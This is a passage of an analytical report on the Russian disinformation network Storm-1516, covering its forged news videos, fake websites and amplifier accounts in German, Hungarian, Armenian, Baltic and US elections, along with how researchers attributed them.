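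- Sim Networks, in the German city of Mannheim, replied that it could deal with such enquiries only on the basis of a court order or an instruction from prosecutors.
- Hostinger, in Lithuania, said it was investigating and would act if necessary.
- Namecheap, in the United States, did not respond.

The campaign continued after the exposure, with the attacks on Merz and the ballot videos. The exposure may have made the fake newspapers less useful, since the ballot videos spread through anonymous accounts on X, which did not need an article on a German site. But the operators had already released the Pennsylvania video on X before anybody exposed the German sites, so they may simply have thought that a video of somebody destroying ballots needed no explanation.

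When Correctiv first asked about the campaign in January, Germany's domestic intelligence service declined to comment on it, but said that registering web addresses for particular subjects fitted known Russian tactics. In February, the government named Storm-1516 within days of the first ballot videos. Correctiv's work probably made that easier, but the interior ministry also pointed to strong parallels with the 2024 American election, which US authorities had already investigated.

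### The official response

On 21 February, two days before the vote, the interior ministry warned the public about the Leipzig and Hamburg videos. It said there were indications of a link to Storm-1516, according to Dawn's *Germany warns of Russian disinformation targeting election*. Russia's embassy in Berlin did not respond to a request for comment. A ministry spokesperson told Der Spiegel that the videos had to be regarded as a deliberate attempt to influence the campaign. VSquare, a Central European investigative journalism group, later reported that German security services attributed the shredding video to Storm-1516.

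Bernhard and Hock report that the German government summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025, nearly ten months after the election, over Moscow's attempt to interfere in it. This went further than the February warning because Germany now held the Russian state responsible. The Russian embassy rejected the accusation.

The EU imposed sanctions on Dougan on 15 December, saying he received Russian support and instructions to influence elections, according to Faktenfackel's *Wie John Mark Dougan Fakes für Russland verbreitet* (2026). Dougan had already denied working for any Russian entity. In a message to Correctiv in January, he called the Russian government "a bunch of idiot bureaucrats who never get anything done". He did not answer Correctiv's more detailed questions about the websites.

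### The state elections of September 2026

Storm-1516 returned to Germany before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September and in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin on 20 September. Bernhard and Hock report that it tried to stir up voters in the first two states. The best-documented fakes were again about ballots. It is not clear who had already recirculated the 2025 shredding video in July.

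In the Saxony-Anhalt video, a man in white gloves took ballots from red envelopes and crossed out the votes for the AfD. He set aside one for the conservative CDU while a voice said in German that such votes were fine. DW's fact-checkers noticed that all three crossed-out votes came with the same name. The ballots also lacked the punched hole that lets blind voters use a template.

Julia Smirnova, a researcher at the German disinformation monitoring centre CeMAS, thought the video was very likely part of Storm-1516. She said several large English-language X accounts from its distribution network had shared the video on 4 and 5 September, according to Faktenfackel's *Gefälschtes Video zu Briefwahlbetrug in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026).

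She came to the same conclusion about a video of a man cutting up AfD ballots in Berlin, which Faktenfackel's *Gefälschtes Video* covers. Its makers had forgotten that Berliners were voting in two elections that day, so the envelopes lacked a second ballot. They had also left out the signed certificate that a postal vote needs to be valid.

The forgeries from Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania were more careful, and the state's chief election official called them "really well made". They showed ballots with no line for the AfD, although the party appeared on all the real ones. Faktenfackel's *Gefälschte MV-Stimmzettel ohne AfD-Zeile* concludes that the versions for different constituencies probably shared a template, but their author is unknown. Euronews' *Wahlen in Deutschland* (2026) says only that the methods in this series of videos resemble Storm-1516's.

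| False ballot videos | Date | Reported reach | Link to Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig and Hamburg | Week before 23 February 2025 | Few views for most posts, more than 500,000 for one | Interior ministry saw indications |
| Saxony-Anhalt | 4–5 September 2026 | More than 100,000 for two videos together | Very likely, according to CeMAS; gnidaproject also attributes it |
| Berlin | 17 September 2026 | More than 300,000 by the next day | Very likely, according to CeMAS |
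| Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania | 20 September 2026 | No total reported | Author unknown |

The view counts for 2026 are a poor guide to how many German voters saw the videos. Much of the known distribution was through English-language accounts, one of which described the AfD as a party that Elon Musk supported. Most people in Saxony-Anhalt already knew the party, so the account was probably writing for readers elsewhere. The posts may have done more to persuade Americans that German elections are rigged than to influence German voters.

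The AfD came first in both eastern states. In Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania it won 38.2 per cent, ahead of the Social Democrats' 35.5. Faktenfackel treats this as evidence against the claim that officials were robbing the party of votes. The mistakes in the forged ballots are better evidence, because a party can win and still lose some votes to fraud. According to n-tv's *NGO stellt massive Desinformation vor Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt fest* (2026), the AfD fell short of an absolute majority in Saxony-Anhalt, so anyone who believed the video could blame fraud for that.

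A second Russian campaign, Matryoshka, was active in the same elections. According to *#TimeToDivideGermany* (Lee, Pfaller and Wolf, 2026), it puts the logos of real news organisations on invented reports, and NewsGuard had found 723 of these, imitating 134 brands, by late July 2026. But *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026) found that its posts about the state elections reached hardly anyone. The five Matryoshka videos DW examined came from accounts with no followers, whereas Storm-1516 could use accounts that already had an audience.

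Even so, a misleading claim with no reported link to either campaign got more views than some of the fakes. On the day of the Saxony-Anhalt election, the newspaper Die Zeit mistakenly reported that officials in Halle had begun counting postal votes before the polls closed. A right-wing journalist posted a screenshot as proof of a scandal and got more than 160,000 views, sixteen times as many as the Storm-1516 video post that DW quoted.

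## Hungary in spring 2026: fake news reports posted straight to X

Before Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, Storm-1516 tried to discredit Péter Magyar and his colleagues in the opposition Tisza party, which was challenging the prime minister, Viktor Orbán of Fidesz. It often used short videos made to look like news reports, which anonymous accounts posted on X. Orbán lost, and by August Magyar was undoing much of what Orbán had built, as Sandor Zsiros describes in Euronews' *How Péter Magyar dismantled Viktor Orbán's built-to-last regime* (2026).

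Journalists reported several other Russian plans to help Orbán. VSquare wrote on 6 March that Moscow had sent GRU-linked advisers to Hungary. Five days later the Financial Times reported that Vladimir Putin had endorsed a plan by the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind earlier influence campaigns. The Washington Post described a proposal by Russia's foreign intelligence service to stage an assassination attempt on Orbán. Some of the evidence for these plans is thin. The Post relied on one unnamed European intelligence document, according to Asym Intel's *FIMI & Cognitive Warfare Monitor* (2026), and there were no known reports of online activity by the Social Design Agency in the campaign, according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*. Storm-1516's work is easier to examine because the network left videos and websites behind.

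### How many stories the network produced

Bloomberg's investigation, with its count of more than 190 fabricated stories, came out later that April. In the first quarter of 2026, the operators produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier, according to Meduza, and in late March and early April new ones appeared almost daily. The stories spread mainly on X, but also on TikTok, Telegram, Facebook and Instagram.

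Other counts support the increase. VIGINUM had found 77 operations by early March 2025, about one a week. If Bloomberg's list includes those 77, it has at least 113 more stories from the following 13 months or so, about two a week. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different criteria. gnidaproject lists at least 32 campaigns that began in the first quarter of 2026: six in January, ten in February and 16 in March. Five of the March campaigns targeted Tisza or its politicians, though gnidaproject considers two of them only likely to be Storm-1516's work.

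Meduza reports several dozen "items" about Hungary and more than 25 about Armenia. But only about a third of Bloomberg's stories, roughly 60, concerned elections, and these should also include at least a dozen about the 2024 American election. Bloomberg may have counted individual videos or posts as items, or classed some of the stories under other subjects.

The Ukrainian Week gives a much larger figure. It reports that Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from Storm-1516 in the first quarter, or over ten a day, but doesn't name a Microsoft publication. It also says over 40 per cent of the narratives in these videos were about Ukraine and roughly a third were about elections. Meduza gives the same proportions for Bloomberg's 190 stories, so the magazine has probably mixed up the two counts.

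Even if Microsoft did record 1,000 videos, they can't have been 1,000 different stories, because gnidaproject found only 32 campaigns in the same months. The total might include many versions of each video, or the work of other Russian groups. One of them, Matryoshka, posts around a dozen fake videos a day, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). That is about 1,100 a quarter, so Microsoft's figure fits Matryoshka at least as well as Storm-1516.

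### The false Euronews report about Magyar

Around 23 March, a video with the branding of the European news broadcaster Euronews appeared on X. Over a collage of images, a computer-generated voice falsely reported that Magyar had called Donald Trump a "senile grandpa" at a rally and promised to withdraw from recent deals with the United States.

The posts linked to a website that imitated Euronews and carried an article on the same story. The site's address began with "euronews" but ended in "us.com". Anonymous accounts on X posted the video with identical captions at the same time, according to Asym Intel. Euronews and gnidaproject had exposed the forgery by 24 March.

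Someone who doubted the video could follow the link and find what looked like the original report. In the false Baerbock story of 2024, the same check would have led to an article that a Nigerian newspaper really had published. In the Hungarian case, the operators had made both the video and the page that seemed to confirm it. Anyone who searched the real Euronews site would have found no such report.

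The identical captions are good evidence that somebody coordinated the accounts, but they don't show who. gnidaproject attributes the video to Storm-1516, whose distribution accounts and copycat sites it has tracked through many other campaigns. Hungarian Conservative, a pro-Orbán outlet, disputed the evidence for that attribution and for the other reports of Russian interference. Asym Intel points out that discrediting investigators is a known Russian technique, but a partisan outlet has its own reasons to reject a story that embarrasses its side. Hungarian Conservative's objections are therefore not evidence of Russian involvement.

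An insult to Trump would have interested Americans at least as much as Hungarians, but two other false stories were aimed more clearly at Hungarian voters. One, from 19 March, accused the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi of helping Ukraine recruit Hungarians for the war, and linked to a newly registered news site with a Hungarian address. The other, from 28 March, connected Tisza's vice-president, Ágnes Forsthoffer, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz examined both.

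The network's accounts also promoted an article that urged Trump to see Tisza as a threat to American interests. Its byline was "Istvan Toth", supposedly a Hungarian freelance journalist, whose name also appeared on articles on several other websites in the United States and the German-speaking countries. gnidaproject found nothing under his name from before 2026 and thinks he is probably invented. The articles attracted little interest, and most of the readers who responded disagreed with them, including one who called Orbán the "Goulash-Putin" and predicted he would be gone by the end of April.

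### What a stolen brand replaces

The operators used to get a foreign newspaper to publish a story so that later posts could cite it. A forged Euronews report has a familiar logo that lends the story authority from the start, so the operators can do the layering while they make the video. They don't need a broker or a newspaper's sales department, and they don't have to wait for an article to appear. There is also no real outlet to label the story "sponsored" or delete it after a complaint. Many more European voters have heard of Euronews than of The South African, which sold space for the Kenyan story.

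But a report under a forged brand is easier to disprove. The Punch really had reported the villa story, whereas Euronews could deny the Magyar report outright and tell its own audience. Nobody had to establish what Magyar had said at his rallies to show that the report was fake. The operators seem to have accepted this weakness in return for speed, which matters more in the last three weeks of a campaign than for a story meant to circulate for months.

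gnidaproject records the page, if any, that each campaign used to support its story. Its entries for the first quarter of 2026 show that imitation had not replaced every older method:

| Supporting page | Campaigns | Details |
|---|---|---|
| New fake or copycat website | 14 | Five copied news brands: Euronews, Politico, TMZ, France-Soir and La France Agricole |
| Turkish-language news outlet | 7 | All for stories about Armenia |
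| YouTube channel | 2 | One carried an eleven-minute video attacking Magyar |
| Political group's website | 1 | Nova Resistência, a Brazilian far-right group |
| None listed | 8 | Six were joint campaigns with the Foundation to Battle Injustice |

None of the 32 entries mentions an African newspaper. Fake websites had become the most common support for a story, but only five of the 14 copied a news organisation. Others invented a publication or posed as an official body, such as Ukraine's anti-corruption agency. Only eight campaigns had no supporting page, and the foundation may have published articles for six of those. Most of the videos therefore went straight to X with a web page to link to, but without an article in a real newspaper.

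The operators had for some time been using real journalists' names to make their stories look credible. In 2025 they attributed invented articles to European reporters, as Antoniuk describes in *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation*. One article falsely claimed that pollution might force the cancellation of an international internet forum in Norway that June. In January 2026 they put a Guardian reporter's name on a false story about Zelensky buying shares in AstraZeneca.

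In February they published a false story linking President Macron to Epstein on a website that imitated France-Soir, and falsely attributed it to a Le Parisien journalist. The real France-Soir is known for conspiracy theories and had published another of the network's stories only weeks earlier. NewsGuard found the claim about Macron in 38,000 posts on X, with a total of 20.4 million views. The French foreign ministry responded through an account it had set up to answer foreign disinformation.

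The fake BBC report about a stolen Cézanne applied the same method to one of the network's oldest subjects, Zelensky's supposed wealth. It falsely claimed that somebody had seen the painting in his office. Brokers had disproved the yacht story from their own records, but few outsiders could check what hung in Zelensky's office. For viewers who trusted the BBC, its name served as evidence in place of a document. The BBC attribution was also the easiest part of the story to check, since the BBC publishes its reports on its own website.

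### Telling Storm-1516 from Matryoshka

Doppelganger, an older Russian campaign, imitated news organisations before Storm-1516 did. It cloned whole newspaper websites, including those of Le Monde and Bild, but has been much less active since 2024. DW calls imitating news organisations "media spoofing". Matryoshka, which Microsoft calls Storm-1679, does it more than any other group.

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* covers all three campaigns. Between March 2023 and September 2026, its analysts found at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 news outlets in 21 countries, according to Novaknown. The fakes used Euronews' name most often (82 reports), and others used the names of the French newspaper Libération (39) and the BBC (30). NewsGuard also counted 25 fakes that used its own name.

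Most of the 906 reports were not Storm-1516's. By late July, NewsGuard had attributed 723 fake reports to Matryoshka. If the two counts use the same records, Matryoshka made at least 79 per cent of the total, and no more than 183 came from Storm-1516 and Doppelganger together. Matryoshka looks much smaller when measured by claims instead of reports. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (December 2025) reported that NewsGuard had debunked just 25 of Matryoshka's false claims since the start of the war.

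The rise in NewsGuard's figures is also uncertain. NewsGuard found 44 forged reports between January and June 2025 and 421 in the same months of 2026, which it first presented in a headline as an increase of 850 per cent. It later dropped the headline and added a note that its 2025 searches had been less rigorous. The number of forgeries probably did grow, but these figures don't show by how much. They also don't confirm Bloomberg's finding that Storm-1516 doubled its output, since they mostly concern another group.

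Matryoshka makes large numbers of crude videos and posts them on X and Telegram, while Storm-1516 makes fewer, more elaborate fakes and spreads them through X accounts that already have large followings. In spring 2026 Matryoshka also spread its videos through hundreds of hacked accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. One account belonged to a professor in Colorado who usually wrote about natural resources and guitars, according to Das (2026). In Hungary, Matryoshka concentrated on stirring up hostility to Ukraine, and Storm-1516 targeted Tisza's politicians.

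It can still be hard to tell who made a particular video. In July 2026, a forged edition of Euronews' programme *Europe Today* falsely claimed that $11 million had gone to Zelensky's parents. It had millions of views, and the subject would have suited Storm-1516, but a Ukrainian government centre attributed it to Matryoshka. In February, the Armenian news outlet CivilNet thought Matryoshka had made a fake that carried CivilNet's logo, but gnidaproject attributed it to Storm-1516. A video's logo and subject are weak evidence of who made it because both groups use the same ones. The supporting website and the accounts that first posted the video are better evidence.

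Novaknown argues that the forgers gain either way, because the smear spreads if people believe a fake, and viewers learn to distrust the broadcaster's logo if journalists expose it. The second claim is plausible, but it needs evidence that people trust Euronews or the BBC less after learning of a forgery. They might equally learn to check the broadcaster's own site.

### The Johnny Midnight account

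The forged reports still needed other accounts to share them with a large audience. Alliance4Europe, a group that tracks foreign interference, describes several kinds of account that systematically spread Storm-1516's material. Some belong to known collaborators with Russia, some are anonymous and pose as news sites, and others are fan accounts for political figures such as Ivanka Trump.

Bloomberg found that an X account called Johnny Midnight had posted almost 60 of the fakes, more than any other account. It had more than 630,000 followers, and nobody has publicly identified its owner. Since February 2024 the account has had a blue tick, which X sells to subscribers and which makes their posts more visible.

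If each of the 60 was a separate story, the account published nearly a third of those Bloomberg identified. That is too many to be chance, and suggests that the owner had a regular source. The source could have been the operators, but someone who followed a few of the network's other accounts would also have seen most of its stories. Knowing how often Johnny Midnight posted a story before anyone else, as @AlphaFox78 had with the Haitian video, would help identify the source.

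The owner could have paid X for the blue tick for the same reasons as any other subscriber, so it isn't evidence that Russia paid the owner. The account's size doesn't prove that anyone paid for its posts either, since sensational stories can attract followers without Russian help.

gnidaproject found a further connection. Johnny Midnight and three other accounts in the network had posted material that OpenAI traced to a group linked to Rybar, a Russian pro-war media project. The US State Department says Rybar receives money from Rostec, the Russian state arms conglomerate. The material did not look like a typical Storm-1516 story, so the accounts were apparently spreading content for more than one Russian campaign. OpenAI also found that the Rybar-linked group had asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running X accounts and a network of amplifiers.

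That makes it plausible that somebody was hiring out the accounts. But Johnny Midnight does not appear on the list, and gnidaproject is not sure whether one organisation controls the whole distribution network or the person running part of it also works for others.

Other distributors have described different arrangements. Simeon Boikov paid @AlphaFox78 about $100 a post. A man who is probably the largest distributor of the network's stories in German told the broadcaster NDR that he got his material from the leader of Nova Resistência and received no money. He had an obvious reason to deny being paid, but he may have posted the stories for free because he agreed with them. gnidaproject had traced some of his other posts to Boikov, so he may have had more than one supplier. The public evidence does not show whether Johnny Midnight's owner is a paid contractor, a volunteer or one of the operators.

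X banned the account after Bloomberg contacted the company about it, then restored it a week later without comment. X may have found no breach of its rules, accepted an appeal or had some other reason, so the reversal does not clear the owner of working with Russia. The owner is a paying subscriber, so X presumably has billing details that outsiders lack and could find out more than Bloomberg did.

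While Bloomberg was investigating, X also removed about 20 other accounts that often spread the fakes, according to Holder and Baker's *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's podcast. Most of the posts Bloomberg identified had no correction from other users. In June 2026, The Ukrainian Week found a false story about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, still on X without a warning label, in a post with at least 2.3 million views.

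## Armenia, the Baltic states and the US midterms: operations after April 2026

Bloomberg's investigation appeared about two months before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. X had removed some of the network's accounts, and anyone interested could now read how the operators worked. They carried on all the same. Their next campaigns relied on methods that investigators had already described, in a different combination for each target:

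| Target | First publication | What made the story look confirmed | Who spread it | Accounts that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | Turkish news outlets, for more than half of the stories | The Turkish articles, and fake local newspapers | More than 450 X accounts | Seven from a marketing network active in the Hungarian campaign |
| Baltic states | X accounts already linked to the network | Imitated news brands, in two of four stories | X accounts, some with large followings | @ROYALMRBADNEWS and @camaradamachado |
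| US Senate candidates | A new X account, in the best-documented case | Forged local television reports for two stories, no article for the third | Fifteen bots, then three large accounts | The three large accounts |

Armenia provides the most evidence but the weakest comparison of activity before and after Bloomberg's report. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Armenian news outlet CivilNet studied 45 campaigns there, using posts from June 2025 to June 2026, and most of that period came before the report. The stories mainly attacked the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Among other things, they falsely claimed that he was giving up territory, would let Turkey open a military base and had agreed to take in 250,000 refugees.

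### The sites behind the Armenian stories

DFRLab looked for features that websites with separate owners would be unlikely to share. It first tested twelve sites, mostly in English and French, that earlier research had associated with Storm-1516, and found that ten were connected. No two sites shared a visitor counter, a server address or a security certificate, the clues that had exposed Dougan's first newspapers. Five used Hostinger, which had also hosted some of the fake German newspapers, and four had at some point used Shinjiru, a Malaysian company, but DFRLab gives these overlaps little weight.

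The construction of the sites was better evidence. Almost all used Fox, a commercial design template, and their pages had nearly the same structure of headings, boxes and links. DFRLab scored this similarity from 0 to 100. Unrelated sites usually score below 50, but Armenia Daily scored 88.3 against the Toronto Journal, a fake newspaper aimed at a different country. The comparison overstates the connection a little, since any two sites with the same template will have a similar structure. A stricter test would have compared these sites with unrelated ones that also use Fox.

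Armenia Daily and Daily Armenia were the most closely connected sites, because they also shared a registered author. Their web addresses had belonged to an Armenian media company and a travel company until 2019. Somebody registered them again through an intermediary in October and November 2025. The media company told DFRLab that it had had no connection with its old address since February 2019. DFRLab thinks the operators may have wanted addresses that search engines had already indexed. An old address also looks less suspicious than the month-old ones used in Germany, though anyone who checks its history will find a six-year gap.

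Some of the Armenian text contained Russian words. In several articles the Russian for "stated" appeared after a quotation, and one word combined the Russian for "headquarters" with a correct Armenian ending. DFRLab found nothing similar on mainstream Armenian sites and concludes that the operators are likely Russian speakers who use automatic translation. The evidence for automatic translation is stronger than the evidence that the operators speak Russian. The words suggest that a machine translated a Russian text, but someone who doesn't know Russian could have used the machine. One of the articles also contained stray fragments of English and Chinese. All of this evidence comes from only three sites.

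DFRLab picked the second group, eighteen Armenian-language sites, at random from a list that the research group CheckFirst had attributed to Storm-1516. The evidence that a single operator ran these sites is very strong. They used sixteen different templates, but all of them used short random image names made from the same unusual set of letters and digits. On every site, at least 91 per cent of the generated names fitted this pattern. DFRLab checked 43 other Armenian outlets, including pro-Russian ones, and found the pattern on none of them. The eighteen sites also shared 476 larger image files, which were byte-for-byte identical but usually renamed on each site.

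Six of the eighteen sites also moved to one server address between November 2025 and January 2026. Two others, registered four days apart in late November, shared another address and two named authors. DFRLab could not find real journalists with the names used on several of the sites, and thinks the names are probably invented.

None of this identifies the operator. DFRLab is explicit that its technical analysis shows a common origin for each of the first two groups and does not, by itself, attribute either to Storm-1516:

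| Group | Evidence of a common operator | Link to Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve sites, mostly in English and French | Strong for ten, none for two | Earlier attributions, and a resemblance to CopyCop's use of one template for many sites |
| Eighteen Armenian-language sites | Very strong | CheckFirst's attribution |
| Turkish news outlets | None | The network's X accounts spread their articles |

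If CheckFirst was wrong about the second group, DFRLab would still have found a centrally run set of fake newspapers, but it might belong to somebody else.

### One article on eighteen sites

On 13 May 2026, less than a month before the election, the same picture appeared on fifteen of the Armenian-language sites within 45 minutes. On each site it illustrated the same article, under an identical page address. The article baselessly claimed that Pashinyan was committing "economic terrorism" against Armenia and attributed the claim to unnamed American journalists. A sixteenth site had the same file, but DFRLab could not recover its upload time. The picture appeared on the last two sites the next morning, in another format.

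An Armenian who saw the article on one site and searched for it would have found it in what looked like seventeen other newspapers, all relying on the anonymous Americans. The network's X accounts used Turkish newspapers in much the same way for English-language readers, so each audience heard that foreigners had broken the story.

The upload times show how the article reached the sites, but not how many Armenians read it. DFRLab concludes that the operation as a whole was mostly for Western and diaspora audiences, because 91 per cent of the X posts in a sample of fifteen campaigns were in English and only two of those campaigns included any Armenian. That conclusion is sound for X but less convincing for the whole operation, since people who cared only about foreign opinion would have little need for eighteen newspapers in Armenian.

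After 13 May, none of the sites used the old pattern for naming pictures. This is one of the few changes of method that can be dated to the weeks after Bloomberg's report, but it may be unrelated to the report. The operators may have updated their publishing software. They weren't reacting to DFRLab's study, because DFRLab did not publish the pattern until 29 July.

### The Turkish newspapers

Turkish outlets were the first to report more than half of the stories. They are real news organisations with their own readers, and range from nationalist and Islamist to left-wing and state-backed. DFRLab ran the same technical tests on them and found no sign of common control. Each story tended to suit the politics of the outlet that published it.

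The operators had used this method in Africa with different outlets, and had adopted it for Armenia before April. Turkish outlets were a sensible choice for stories about concessions to Turkey. On X, the accounts amplifying the stories cited "Turkish media reports", as if several newsrooms had investigated independently.

DFRLab did not establish that the Turkish outlets were taking part in the laundering, and it is unclear what their editors knew. Somebody may have paid or deceived them, or they may have printed stories they liked without checking them closely.

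DFRLab, citing VIGINUM and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, says Storm-1516 is moving from obviously fake sites to legitimate foreign outlets. That is true of Armenia, but gnidaproject's list for early 2026 contains twice as many campaigns that used a fake or copycat website as campaigns that used a Turkish article. The operators seem to use whatever is available for each country.

### The accounts that spread the Armenian stories

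To find accounts that worked together, DFRLab compared the wording of their posts. It gave each word or pair of words in a post a weight:

weight = tf × log(N / n)

Here tf is the term's frequency in the post, N is the total number of posts and n is the number that contain the term. A word that appears in every post gets a weight of zero, so an unusual phrase counts for much more than "Pashinyan". DFRLab then scored how closely the weighted terms of two posts matched, from 0 for no shared terms to 1 for identical posts, and treated anything above 0.75 as highly similar. Six accounts each posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns.

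DFRLab warns that journalists covering the same event will use the same names and terms without coordinating. This warning applies less when the event never happened, because the accounts couldn't have reported it independently and must have had a common source. However, the score can't show whether they copied one another or followed instructions.

The busiest account, @DangerousThinking, posted in 26 of the 45 campaigns. It had published more than 373,000 posts since May 2023, over 325 a day, and about 94 per cent of the 2026 posts that DFRLab examined were reposts. Seven other accounts belonged to a network that Clemson researchers had found before the Hungarian election. These were commercial marketing accounts, many linked to Nigeria or other African countries, that had switched from promotions to politics. The researchers thought the accounts were probably being paid.

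DFRLab has moderate confidence that some accounts were also paid to promote the Armenian stories. On 27 May, an X user posted a screenshot of a supposed offer of €100 to a French user for sharing a video about Pashinyan. Nobody has confirmed that the screenshot is genuine. The sum is close to the $100 that Simeon Boikov paid @AlphaFox78 in 2024, which makes the offer plausible, but a hoaxer could have copied the sum from reports of that payment.

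In the fifteen sampled campaigns, 475 posts received over 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, or about one for every 850 views. The false story about territory had the most views, at 24 million. A false story about the private life of Pashinyan's wife had only seven million, but its posts drew far more interactions on average. Over the last five campaigns, the share of accounts with X's verification mark fell from 59 per cent in one to 30 per cent in another, yet the second had more views. Any loss of verified helpers in the spring therefore did not obviously reduce the operators' audience.

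### Four false stories about the Baltic states

In August 2026 the same kind of campaign reached Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories that circulated between 30 July and 17 August. Accounts with a record of sharing Storm-1516's material "initiated or joined in" spreading these stories, so the lab does not say that the network started all four. The report reproduces three early posts, two from @ROYALMRBADNEWS and one from @camaradamachado.

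The operators seem to have skipped both the burner account and the paid newspaper article. Amplifier accounts that investigators already knew introduced the stories on X, which makes attribution easier. In two cases, the stories imitated a news brand to appear credible, as in Hungary that spring.

*Latvijoje*, an article on the Lithuanian news site 15min, recounts one false story from those weeks, that a Ukrainian soldier had shot dead three NATO soldiers during Baltic Trust 26, an exercise in Latvia. On 14 August, Latvia's armed forces denied that anyone had died and blamed a coordinated campaign that included artificial X accounts, some of them verified and with many followers (Latvian Ministry of Defence, *Tiek izplatīta dezinformācija par militārajām mācībām "Baltic Trust 26"*). Some posts carried a forged Euronews report. The dates and the forged brand match DFRLab's description, so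 this was very probably one of the four stories it describes.

The armed forces were best placed to know whether soldiers had died at their own exercise, but the story accused them of letting it happen, so a suspicious reader could take their denial as a cover-up. Euronews did not have this problem when it disowned the video, but its fact-check (Euronews, 2026) came out on 7 September, more than three weeks after the Latvian statement.

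DFRLab thinks the campaign was meant to weaken international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. The shooting story would serve both purposes, since it makes a NATO exercise look badly run and a Ukrainian soldier look like a danger to his allies. Its main audience may not have been Latvian. The Baltic states depend on larger allies for their defence, and voters in the allied countries might be less willing to send troops to a place where they believed soldiers had been killed by their own side.

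The lab places the campaign in the context of fears that Russia might test NATO with a hybrid attack. The CIA director reportedly visited Moscow on 25 August to warn against attacking NATO countries. The last of the four stories had appeared eight days earlier, so the stories can't have been a response to the visit. The timing also doesn't show that they were preparation for an attack. The Baltic leaders said at the time that the level of threat from Russia had not changed.

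Latvian analysts noticed that the accounts got little genuine engagement for their size, much as DFRLab had found with the Armenian posts. A large following may include many people or bots that never read the posts.

Euronews' *How Russia targets Baltics' elections from fake NATO deaths to Epstein* (2026) covers a report on Russia-linked campaigns around elections in Estonia and Latvia. The report found that these campaigns focused more on confusing people about security than on candidates or the voting process. In Germany, Hungary and the United States, by contrast, Storm-1516 targeted individual politicians or forged evidence of election fraud.

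### The false accusation against James Talarico

The operators reused an old plot for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. On 20 October, an X account published two videos in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of abusing him as a pupil in 2012. Talarico had taught at the San Antonio school named in the post. The account used the name of a real former pupil, as the false accusation against Tim Walz had done two years earlier.

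Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that when the fact-checking site telephoned him the next day, he said he was not the man in the video. He said Talarico had been "a great teacher" who had never mistreated him. He thought somebody had used pictures and posts from his Facebook page to make what he called "very bad AI".

This time the operators copied a real man's face as well as his name. Hany Farid, who had also examined the Walz video, judged that the Talarico one was likely AI-generated. A detection tool used by Lead Stories gave the two videos scores of 99.1 and 99.8 per cent. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, says that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to give them somebody else's face. That would explain why the videos looked synthetic even if the operators did not generate them entirely with AI.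 Because the face was copied, yearbook photographs could no longer expose the impostor, as they had in 2024, but anyone checking the story could still phone the real man.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) follows the route of the videos in unusual detail. It does not name the candidate, but the dates and circumstances match:

1. Somebody created the X account in September. It had few followers, and although its profile placed it in the United States, X warned that it might be using a proxy to disguise its location.
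2. As soon as the account posted the videos, 15 others shared them. Linvill identified these as bots.
3. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings put one of the videos in new posts of their own. All three had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships on X.
4. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

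The operators went directly from seeding to amplification, without a newspaper article or supporting website, and relied on the supposed witness to be convincing. The last step resembles what Woke Martin did for the Cartier story in 2023, except that Woke Martin was trying to attract the first large account, and here three large accounts had already joined in. The new posts also separated the video from the account that first published it, so people who saw them had no immediate reason to notice how new that account was.

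One of the videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the security company Alethea. The Walz video had drawn about six times as many in a similar time. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the owners of the other two had deleted their posts. These removals may partly explain the lower number, but a Senate race in one state would also have interested fewer people than a vice-presidential candidate two weeks before the election.

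Researchers quickly attributed the videos to Storm-1516. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, did so with high confidence on 21 October, according to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026). Linvill agreed, as did several other groups.

### Two forged television reports

The other two false stories imitated local television news. One used the branding of Cleveland 19, a station in Ohio, to accuse the Democratic candidate Sherrod Brown of sexual assault, and showed pictures of real people who had worked for him. A former intern told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up" (*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, MPR News, 2026).

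The second video used the name of WABI, a TV station in Maine, and falsely claimed that the Democratic candidate Troy Jackson had threatened his staff with an axe. An account called ALERT X posted it on 28 October. The next day WABI's general manager said the video was fabricated and appeared to have a synthetic voice, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026).

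*Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article on the activist news site YAC News, says the makers of both videos dubbed new words over genuine broadcasts. Test results for the Jackson video support this, as the detection tool rated the speech 99.1 per cent likely to be AI-generated but the pictures only 12.3 per cent. Unlike KBSF-TV, the invented station of 2024, WABI was a real broadcaster that voters in Maine already knew.

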